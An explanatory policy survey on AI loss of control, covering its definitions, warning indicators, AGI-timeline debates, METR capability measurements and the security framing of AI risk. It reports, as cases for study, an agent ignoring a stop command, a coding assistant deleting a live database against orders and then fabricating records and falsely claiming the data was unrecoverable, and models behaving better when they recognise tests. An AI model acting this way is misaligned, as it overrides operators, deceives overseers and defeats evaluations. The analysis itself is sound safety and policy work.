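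- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. One example is an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking, when the user had only told it to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The other four belong here.

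Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion in damage. The figure is an inflation-adjusted version of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 federal assessment used to classify a cyberattack on data as a national event. They do not count deviation as loss of control, partly because they fear that too many false alarms would make people dismiss the subject.

The graph is less informative than it looks, because it uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, which puts every scenario on one diagonal line. An AI system that survived on the internet for ten years, resisted every attempt to remove it and did little damage would be extremely persistent, but by cost alone it would count as a deviation. Many alignment researchers would consider it a clear case of loss of control.

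The scenarios also provide little support for a $1.4 billion threshold. The least costly of the 12 involves losses of about $30 billion, more than 20 times as much. Scenario writers tend to describe disasters rather than near misses, so the lack of small examples may be due more to the genre than to the concept.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact and that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map* describes how a misaligned AI system that does AI research might pass its misalignment on to its successors. A cost threshold could miss this danger for a long time because it need not cause any financial loss at first.

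### An agent that ignores a stop command

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book lorries. An employee tells it to stop, but it keeps booking for an hour, until an engineer revokes its access. The agent wastes $50,000 and leaves no copies of itself elsewhere.

| Definition | Is this loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply | The agent used no force |
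| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | It disobeyed its operator |
| EU code | Literally yes | Staff could not reliably stop it for an hour |
| Somani and colleagues | Probably not | Oversight failed, but catastrophe was not a realistic result |
| Stix and colleagues | No | It is a deviation |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Regaining control was cheap |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No, but a warning sign | The operator contained it, though it resisted a command in real use |
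| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | The engineer had a clear way to regain control |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for the company | It could not achieve its goal of ending the bookings |

The EU verdict is debatable. The code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market, so Stix and colleagues think the drafters did not mean to include small incidents like this one.

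If the same agent had been running a regional power grid, the incident would probably count as loss of control under RAND Europe's definition, even if the agent had behaved the same way and the engineer had stopped it just as quickly. RAND Europe includes consequences that are only "potentially catastrophic", so its definition can cover a near miss, which the international report's definition excludes when control is easy to regain.

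### IST's warning signs

The method of indications and warning dates from the Cold War, when American intelligence analysts listed in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as deploying forces or building up equipment. An item on such a list is an indicator, and evidence that it is actually happening is an indication. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew up seven indicators for AI:

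- scheming, or secretly pursuing misaligned goals
- manipulating vulnerable people
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal because it happened to work in training
- drift, in which good behaviour gradually deteriorates

They combined these with a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0 nobody has observed any indicators, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. At Level 4 incidents are widespread, with concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the controls have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale. The freight agent would be at Level 2.

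Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the report, says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. But the scale also counts indicators, and the two tests can give different results. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated orders to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. IST links the incident to deception, self-preservation and scheming. Three indicators in one case, concealment, and measurable harm are all signs of Level 4, but people contained the damage quickly. Stix and colleagues use the same incident as an example of deviation. IST takes no position on the current level, so it's unclear which test would take precedence.

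Some of the indicators are also too broad. IST treats security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found them in about 12% of more than 7,700 files. But a model may write insecure code simply because it programs poorly. If ordinary mistakes count as indications, there will always be some, and officials will learn little about control from them.

### When a model behaves differently under test

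An AI model may behave well when it recognises a test. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) report that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown. This does not mean the model acted on the possibility, but OpenAI and Apollo found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of an evaluation.

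A hypothetical example shows how this weakens a good test result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a test catches 90% of such models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. If misaligned models recognise the test half the time and behave perfectly when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance to about 6%. If they always recognise the test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

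Finding no indications in tests therefore does not prove safety under IST's method. The method works best for actions that leave traces outside the model, such as unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions or large transfers of data. Scheming is much harder to observe because the sign is a difference between a model's outward behavior and what it is trying to do.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili therefore want more monitoring after deployment, along with gradual release and repeated authorisation. Anthropic noticed the most worrying behaviour only during later internal use. Monitoring would help even if a model recognised every test, but it finds problems when the system is already in use. IST warns that by Level 4 such systems may be widely used and act faster than people can respond.

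### Which disagreements change policy

The dispute over whether the freight agent was out of control is mostly about wording. Apollo calls the incident a deviation and IST would call it an indication, but both would want someone to record it and look for a pattern. Much of the disagreement about scale also disappears once writers specify who has lost control of what.

The threshold matters more when a law attaches duties or powers to it. A low threshold makes sense for incident reports, which take little effort to file and let investigators learn from small failures, while closing data centres or cutting off networks calls for a higher one. A single definition for both would either produce more reports than officials could handle or give them emergency powers over minor failures, such as a malfunctioning booking agent. Legislators could avoid this by setting separate thresholds, even if researchers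 never agree on what the term means.

The right policy also depends on whether the AI system is an adversary, because a circuit breaker that ends an accident may only delay an opponent. It depends too on whether "loss of control" includes people gradually surrendering control to AI, because shutdown switches and warning levels would not have helped the clinicians keep their skills. They would have needed regular practice without AI and an employer willing to pay for it.

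Other precautions do not depend on how researchers define loss of control. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where companies use an AI system, what it can access and what it may do without approval. A spending cap on the freight agent would have reduced the damage whether the agent had misunderstood the order, malfunctioned or deliberately ignored it.

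## 2025–2026: The dispute in policy journals over whether AGI is near

Researchers who tried to define loss of control thought it worth preparing for AI powerful enough to cause it, but many security scholars doubted that such AI was near. On 30 July 2025, a commentary from CNAS (2025) praised Trump's AI Action Plan for leaving out the term "AGI", which the commentator considered arbitrary and a distraction from putting AI to use. The next day, RAND posted Chorev and Predd's Foreign Affairs essay urging leaders to plan for AGI. In late September, the magazine published "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", which attacked Washington's interest in AGI.

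### Where officials and analysts argue

Foreign Affairs, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, lets think-tank staff reach officials who would not read a long report. Many of its contributors have held office. Ben Buchanan, for instance, was on CSET's founding team and advised Biden's White House on AI before co-writing *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) for the magazine. Think tanks treat such essays as part of their output, and RAND lists Chorev and Predd's in its catalogue.

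Among other outlets, War on the Rocks publishes quick commentary on defence, and Lawfare covers law and security. Texas National Security Review and Survival, the journal of London's International Institute for Strategic Studies, publish longer research articles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists grew out of scientists' fears about the atomic bomb they had helped build.

| Date | Outlet | Subject | Treatment of AI that escapes control |
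|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Texas National Security Review | AI and the balance of power | Mostly outside its scope |
| April 2019 | Foreign Affairs | Dangers of an AI race | Dismissed as a "robot uprising" |
| 2021 | Texas National Security Review | Whether an AI arms race exists | Unsafe weapons, not runaway AI |
| May 2023 | Foreign Affairs | AI catastrophe in China | Accidents and poor crisis management |
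| 2024 | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | RAND's biological experiment | None, because the subject was misuse |
| July 2025 | Foreign Affairs | Planning for AGI | Catastrophe is one reason to plan |
| September 2025 | Foreign Affairs | The "AGI delusion" | An example of Washington's fixation |
| April 2026 | Foreign Affairs | American and Chinese work on AI safety | Safety is the main subject |

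Eight articles are too few to rank the outlets, but the five from Foreign Affairs show how much that magazine's coverage changed. In 2019 it consisted of a sentence about robots, and by 2026 the magazine was running *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026). The articles it published along the way took different views. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* told Washington that AGI might come soon and that there was "no time to spare". *The Myth of the AI Race*, published after the Action Plan, denied that either the United States or China could dominate the technology.

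### The case against chasing AGI

Michael Horowitz, who worked on new technology at the Pentagon under Biden, and Lauren Kahn of CSET wrote the September article, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025). They accepted that AI was very powerful and still improving, but objected to treating the contest with China as a race in which the first country to build AGI wins everything.

Horowitz and Kahn began by arguing that a policy of reaching AGI first has no clear goal, because researchers can't agree on what AGI is. They thought progress would probably come in steps across many kinds of AI, "for now, and possibly forever".

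Sam Altman compared OpenAI's work to the Manhattan Project shortly before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, but Horowitz and Kahn saw the model as a normal advance. They thought the best language models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 models, including shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning.

They argued mainly that adoption matters more than invention, a point from Horowitz's earlier research that Mitre had cited to the Senate. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, but more than a century passed before Nikola Tesla developed alternating current, and most homes got power outlets later still. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, yet the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that excelled at production. China was putting robots to work faster than the United States and wanted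 widespread use of AI across its industries by 2027.

American organisations were struggling to do the same. Horowitz and Kahn cited industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reached production, and a forecast that companies would scrap 40% of their AI agent deployments by 2027. They wanted the government to train its staff, modernise its data systems, spend billions of dollars on AI for its own use and support university research.

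Finally, they feared that pursuing AGI would take effort away from this work. They pointed to a Senate bill for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI and to a congressional commission that wanted a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such a programme could take money, engineers and electricity that adoption needs, but a committee would use almost none of these. Their argument is therefore much stronger against racing to AGI than against preparing for it. Horowitz and Kahn themselves said officials should not stop thinking about AGI.

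The policy they recommended resembles the one Lonergan and Jensen reached at CSIS through their case for restraint.

### A stronger form of doubt

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, went much further that November. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), he put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He compared talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world, and suspected that much of it was "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. AI companies, defence contractors and Pentagon buyers stood to gain from such talk.

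Lindsay's jokes rested on a theory of war. He accepted that sensors can observe more than people can, that weapons can act faster, and that AI can fill in missing data, but someone still has to decide what the war is for and what is worth dying for. He argued that machines cannot make these judgements because they have no commitments and nothing at stake, so more automation would make armies depend more on people. He worried about ordinary failures, such as commanders starting a long war because they trusted AI to win it quickly, or investors losing faith in AI and causing a financial crisis.

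His near-zero estimate uses a demanding definition of AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area. An AI could fall well short of that and still do most AI research or break into a power grid. A system can also be misaligned without having a stake in the outcome.

Lindsay also accused writers on AGI of contradicting themselves, for example by predicting both that humanity would lose control and that one country would dominate the world. Some of these apparent contradictions are lists of possible outcomes, and a writer can consistently say that either of two outcomes may happen even if both cannot. Lindsay could fairly reply that a theory that allows every outcome is of little use to military planners.

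### Three separate doubts

"AGI sceptic" can mean someone who doubts that AGI is near, that it would transform relations between states, or that it could kill everyone. People often hold one of these views without the others.

| Author | Is AGI near? | Would it decide power between states? | Could people lose control or go extinct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Unlikely | Adoption matters more than being first | They did not examine it |
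| Lindsay | Almost certainly not | No, because human judgement still governs war | He did not consider it a real worry |
| Fearon | Not his subject | It would not safely disarm a nuclear power | He feared small groups with terrible weapons |
| Stokes | He assumed AGI for the sake of argument | The first country might fail to benefit | He included loss of control |
| Vermeer | Not his subject | Not his subject | Extinction would be very hard but not impossible |

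Doubt about timing is the easiest of the three for events to disprove. A writer in Lawfare pointed out that even if AGI came ten years after the then-popular date of 2027, it would still arrive long before surveyed AI researchers expected. They did not give even odds of all human labour being automated until the 2100s. The writer argued that a ten-year delay would change which policies made sense.

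Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expected AGI to add to the security landscape instead of replacing it, as earlier innovations that do not work by physical force have done. Her doubt about AGI's strategic effect could be justified even if AGI arrived next year.

Doubts about whether AGI is near, or whether armies will adopt it quickly, do not rule out extinction or loss of control. An AI that arrives in 2045 could still escape human control, even if armies had not adopted it.

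### Planning without agreeing on a date

Chorev and Predd's title, "America Should Assume the Worst About AI", sounds more certain than their argument. They wrote that nobody could know how AI would develop or change national security, and asked leaders to weigh competing strategies with humility. They wanted the government to be able to adapt its plans, whether it was "bullish or bearish" about the technology, and to take practical steps that would reduce risks and make the United States more competitive. They expected some measures that seemed unnecessary in 2025 to look obvious in hindsight.

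Hindsight is weak evidence here, because people forget the precautions that turned out to be useless. A simple calculation with invented figures supports their case better. Suppose an emergency plan costs $100 million and would reduce the damage from a runaway AI by $50 billion. The plan is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 0.2%. A crash programme that costs $200 billion, and would bring benefits of $1 trillion if AGI came on schedule, is worth buying only if the chance of that is above 20%. This is why people can reject a race and still want a plan. Horowitz and Kahn's doubts could easily justify rejecting the crash programme but not the emergency plan, while rejecting both would require Lindsay's level of confidence.

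Horowitz was evidently willing to work with the planners. In the month his article appeared, he, Mitre and Predd were among the series editors of the collection on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues.

Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist, agreed with the sceptics about definitions. In *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025), he wrote that nobody knows what AGI is, whether it is possible or whether people could survive it, but unlike the sceptics, he did not think this uncertainty excused ignoring it.

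A strategy of adoption also depends on uncertain assumptions about AI. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that appeared on the site Kritik Bakis, observes that people who want to prioritize innovation assume that breakthroughs build on each other and are hard to copy. People who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the reverse. The essay proposes choosing policies that would work across eight possible worlds.

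RAND's September 2026 strategy for superintelligence applied the same idea on a larger scale. Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 473* as a case for the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. The strategy includes AI safety research, ways to verify international agreements and "break-glass" plans for crises. It would also overhaul security agencies so that they can use AI, which is much of what Horowitz and Kahn had asked for. But keeping every option open is expensive, and a government with a limited budget still has to decide which to fund first.

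### What METR measured in November 2026

The testing nonprofit METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's time horizon.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

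Models did worse at tasks that require judgement, though they were improving there too. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success takes years to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found a clear acceleration since 2024, but its evidence came mainly from programming and mathematics.

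One statistical question about the trend is whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early growth less impressive, but not the recent growth, which has been on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

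The other question is whether METR knows how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons themselves or cut them by more than half. If METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong.

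Naam (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those AI could handle inside OpenAI and 41 times those it could handle inside Google. He also found that the gap was widening.

If the 33-fold gap stays constant, it would mean a delay of only about 18 months at METR's rate of doubling, so AI's performance on real work would reach today's estimated level in the spring of 2028. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam found, the delay could be far longer.

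METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked directly at real work. According to press reports, it found that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. But much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible readings, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders have to take the most important measurement largely on trust.

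### Which arguments survive faster progress

Horowitz and Kahn's phrase "shallow reasoning" no longer fits models that can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled programmer 27 hours. Their inference from GPT-5 was also unreliable, because rapid growth can consist of steps that each look ordinary. If developers released a model every two months at METR's pace, each could handle tasks only about 50% longer than the last, but after ten releases the tasks would be more than 30 times as long.

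The record of failed forecasts supports neither side. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too cautious, because a new Claude model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). METR's figure in November was 27 hours, so her original forecast may have been more accurate than her revision, although METR used a harder set of tasks and the comparison is not conclusive.

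The complaint about definitions has held up well. CSET's Helen Toner, who takes loss of control seriously, argued in 2026 that the term "AGI" had stopped being useful as early as 2022. ChatGPT was clearly general by then but not human-level in most ways, so Toner thought the term now made different listeners imagine very different things. This is a good reason to write policies around specific abilities, such as automating AI research, but it doesn't justify having no policy.

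Adoption still matters, especially for armies. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior security leaders on OpenAI's behalf. One of them, Richard Danzig, had warned in 2018 that the military would lose control of its creations. He told the interviewers that AI's effect on the armed forces depended mainly on how well the forces absorbed it, and compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

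Adopting AI slowly may not protect a country from a rival that adopts it faster. Pruet and colleagues imagined AI making submarine-detection research ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's planned new missile submarines went on its first patrol.

The adoption argument is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company can use a new model to work on its own code the same day, without waiting for Pentagon procurement or for factories to reorganise. If this leads to a system its developers can't control, the comparison with electricity's slow spread through American homes will have been wrong.

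### Who changed their minds

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, moved towards the sceptics in 2025. He had helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* in March and was still promoting AGI in April, according to Fortune (2025). In August, he and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley should stop fixating on superhuman AI. This was more a change of emphasis than a full reversal, since someone can fear a race to superintelligence and still think companies talk about it too much. That summer, Altman, whose company was founded to build AGI, called it "not a super-useful term".

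Forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, for the defence news site Defense One, that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) collected other revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause.

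These people already spent their days thinking about AI timelines, so their conversion is weak evidence of how security scholars think. Horowitz and Kahn published another article on military adoption, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, in February 2026, but it would be unfair to expect them to retract a forecast whose date has not passed. In January, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had predicted that the debate between believers and sceptics would end that year, but in mid-November Mowshowitz still included a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

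## 2025–2026: Whether treating AI risk as a security problem clarifies or distorts it

In the first half of 2025, two governments took the word "safety" out of the names of the offices that test advanced AI. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. On 3 June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names implied that the dangers of AI are mainly a matter of national security, an idea that critics and defenders of the security think tanks were already arguing about.

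### What changed besides the names

In 2023 the British institute set out to "explore all the risks" of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the institute's new name, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle still said the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement ten days later, recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he warned that danger might also come "from the models themselves".

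The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and does not mention loss of control.

| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden flaws in rivals' AI |
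| AI that acts against its operators | In Kyle's statement to Parliament, but not in the press release | Not mentioned |
| Main partners | Defence laboratory, cybersecurity agency, Home Office | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, energy and homeland security departments |
| Commercial role | Meant to build public confidence in AI | Industry's main contact in government, opposes "burdensome" foreign rules |

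The British institute continued to study AI that misbehaves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an incident report the institute published in 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. CAISI may do similar work, because its remit covers vulnerabilities in American systems as well as foreign ones, but the announcement contains no instruction to do so.

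### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in a 1998 book. They argued that a danger, however large, becomes a security issue only when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation, and an audience accepts this. The government can then take measures that people would normally reject. Terrorism led governments to hold suspects without trial and road accidents did not, although between 1994 and 2004 terrorists killed about 5,300 people a year worldwide and road accidents killed about 150,000 a year in just 56 countries.

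The theory draws attention to who is claiming that a threat exists, what they want to protect and what they want permission to do, without implying that the threat is imaginary. With AI, they might want to protect the United States or humanity, and these two goals can require opposite policies.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 25 statements by government agencies, technical bodies and the media, finds both versions. It also distinguishes language about threats, which names an adversary and justifies extraordinary measures, from language about risks, which favours prevention through ordinary rules. By that test, much of the think tanks' work is only mildly securitizing. RAND Europe's advice on incident reporting, for example, would suit an aviation regulator. Governments also mean different things by security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*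 (2026) compares American, European and Chinese policy and finds that similar language leads to different practices, and that Chinese officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development.

### The case for the security frame

Security agencies have staff with clearances, who can see intelligence on what rivals are building and who is trying to steal it. They also have large budgets and long practice in planning for events that may never happen. Alignment researchers and consumer regulators usually lack these advantages. IST's warning levels and RAND's crisis exercises both came from the security tradition, and it is hard to think of another part of government that would have produced them.

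The security frame also helps politically. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by Chris MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says CAISI keeps the old institute's core mission under a new name and credits support from both parties. This account is plausible, since the Trump administration dropped Biden's AI order but kept his testing office. Describing the office's work as security probably made that easier.

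An institute can survive and still be weak, as the proposed cuts to CAISI's budget show. A better test would compare each institute's staff, money and access to unreleased models before and after the change. Neither announcement gave these figures.

### A danger from one's own system

Defence and intelligence agencies exist mainly to deal with adversaries, and CAISI's instructions reflect this by directing it to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in AI from hostile countries. An American model that had learned in training to deceive its testers might behave the same way with no foreign government involved.

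Rendall, an international relations scholar, and his two co-authors object that security analysts are familiar with two dangers of an AI race, defeat and war, but tend to leave out the third, that nobody controls the winner's system. They call any analysis that omits it "drastically incomplete". The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* makes the broader point that AI risk does not belong to any single field or "threat actor".

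Defenders of the security approach can reply that hostile states are a real threat, and that a stolen or sabotaged model may be the most likely to escape control. They can add that armed forces have long guarded against their own mistakes, for instance with the physical locks on nuclear weapons that Danzig used as a model for AI. Both replies are fair, but they show only that security institutions can deal with internal dangers, not that they will look for those dangers first.

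So far the only evidence comes from simulations, such as the RAND exercise in which players' advice depended on whether China was responsible. The most useful evidence would be a real emergency in which officials lost time by blaming a foreign government for an AI system's own behaviour.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if a government tries to win at AI because it sees AI as a contest between states, its reasoning defeats itself. They accept the two assumptions that people who favour a race need, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They derive three dangers from these assumptions, without trying to show that superintelligence is possible or likely to escape.

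The first risk is war, because a rival that saw the project as a threat to its survival might attack. A country could avoid war if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

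Loss of control also becomes more dangerous, because a system able to defeat a rival superpower could defeat its owner too. The system would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for anyone else to catch up, and that speed would leave researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even an AI system that obeyed its owners would give a few officials or executives overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

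Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Your payoff if you hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Your payoff if you race** | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above one in nine, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

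But the result depends on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, a government would need to be 33% sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough. The zero matters even more, because it makes falling behind only slightly worse than both sides racing. If a government counted domination by its rival as −100, it would hold back only if it were about 93% sure that the rival would too. Many officials who favour a race probably see the choice this way, so they could accept the logic of the trust dilemma and still refuse to rely on it.

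The argument also addresses only a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that the dominant American policy is to keep a general lead in technology, which does not require such a race. The argument also does not apply to people who expect AI to spread gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn do, because they do not hold its first assumption.

The best-known reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage to work on alignment when it mattered most. He thought a lead of a year or two might allow an extra six months for that work. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not attack in the meantime and that Washington would choose to slow down. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A government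 that has spent years calling second place intolerable may also find it hard to decide that its lead is big enough to let it slow down.

To show that racing raises the risk, researchers would need cases in which developers cut tests or weakened safeguards because a rival was close. Most of the existing evidence is theoretical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a mathematical model in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous and spending on safety can backfire by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly turned to military force.

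The evidence that talk of a race affects regulation is more direct. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that AI companies filled their advice on the federal AI Action Plan with appeals to national security, and argues that these appeals turn ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has cited the danger of falling behind when opposing AI rules. This evidence shows that the argument is politically useful, but it does not yet show that any particular model is less safe as a result.

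The United States and China also may not both be racing. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in China's public words or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that Washington has allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. They worry that China may start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

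### Secrecy and shared safety work

Once officials treat AI as a security matter, they can classify research and restrict who takes part in it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes these powers as unique to security establishments. Rendall and colleagues fear that using them would obstruct public debate and cooperation between American and Chinese safety researchers.

Suppose an American company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. If the government classifies the finding because it reveals how the company trains its models, a Chinese company may keep using the method. Its faulty model could then cause damage in both countries.

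Those who treat AI risk as a security problem answer that some secrecy improves safety, since anyone who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A government could try to keep weights secret while publishing findings about failures, but a detailed account of a failure sometimes reveals how the model works.

Inspections raise a similar problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence, because building it would require conspicuously large data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. They admit that the exception would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.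 Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make widely available hardware sufficient.

The critics' argument would be considerably stronger if they could point to a case where classification kept a safety finding from people who needed it, but secrecy would make such a case hard to document. The two institutes' public plans offer some reassurance, since CAISI is to lead unclassified tests and Britain has promised to share its research with allies, though these don't include China.

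### Weapons of mass destruction and AI already in use

*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that officials have worried so much about chatbots helping to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons that they have neglected the AI that armed forces use to watch people and choose targets. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wrote the paper with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal.

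Khlaaf and colleagues focus on Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems used in Gaza, which they say relied on error-prone personal data and contributed to many civilian deaths. They also show how rules written for one danger can miss another. Biden's AI order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Almost no model had reached that threshold by 2024, and it left out existing military uses. Guarding model weights is not enough either, because attackers can extract some of the training data just by querying a model. If that data includes personal information, it may help an enemy find people. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want personal data kept out of commercial models, and suggest that armed forces may have to keep their own AI separate from those models.

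Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, extend the criticism to people who warn about extinction. In the 1960s and 1970s, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop methods for deciding how safe a dangerous technology has to be. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let the public's representatives decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI has no such agreed limit. In their view, AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and "existential" risk to set their own limits and to excuse military systems that would fail ordinary safety engineering.

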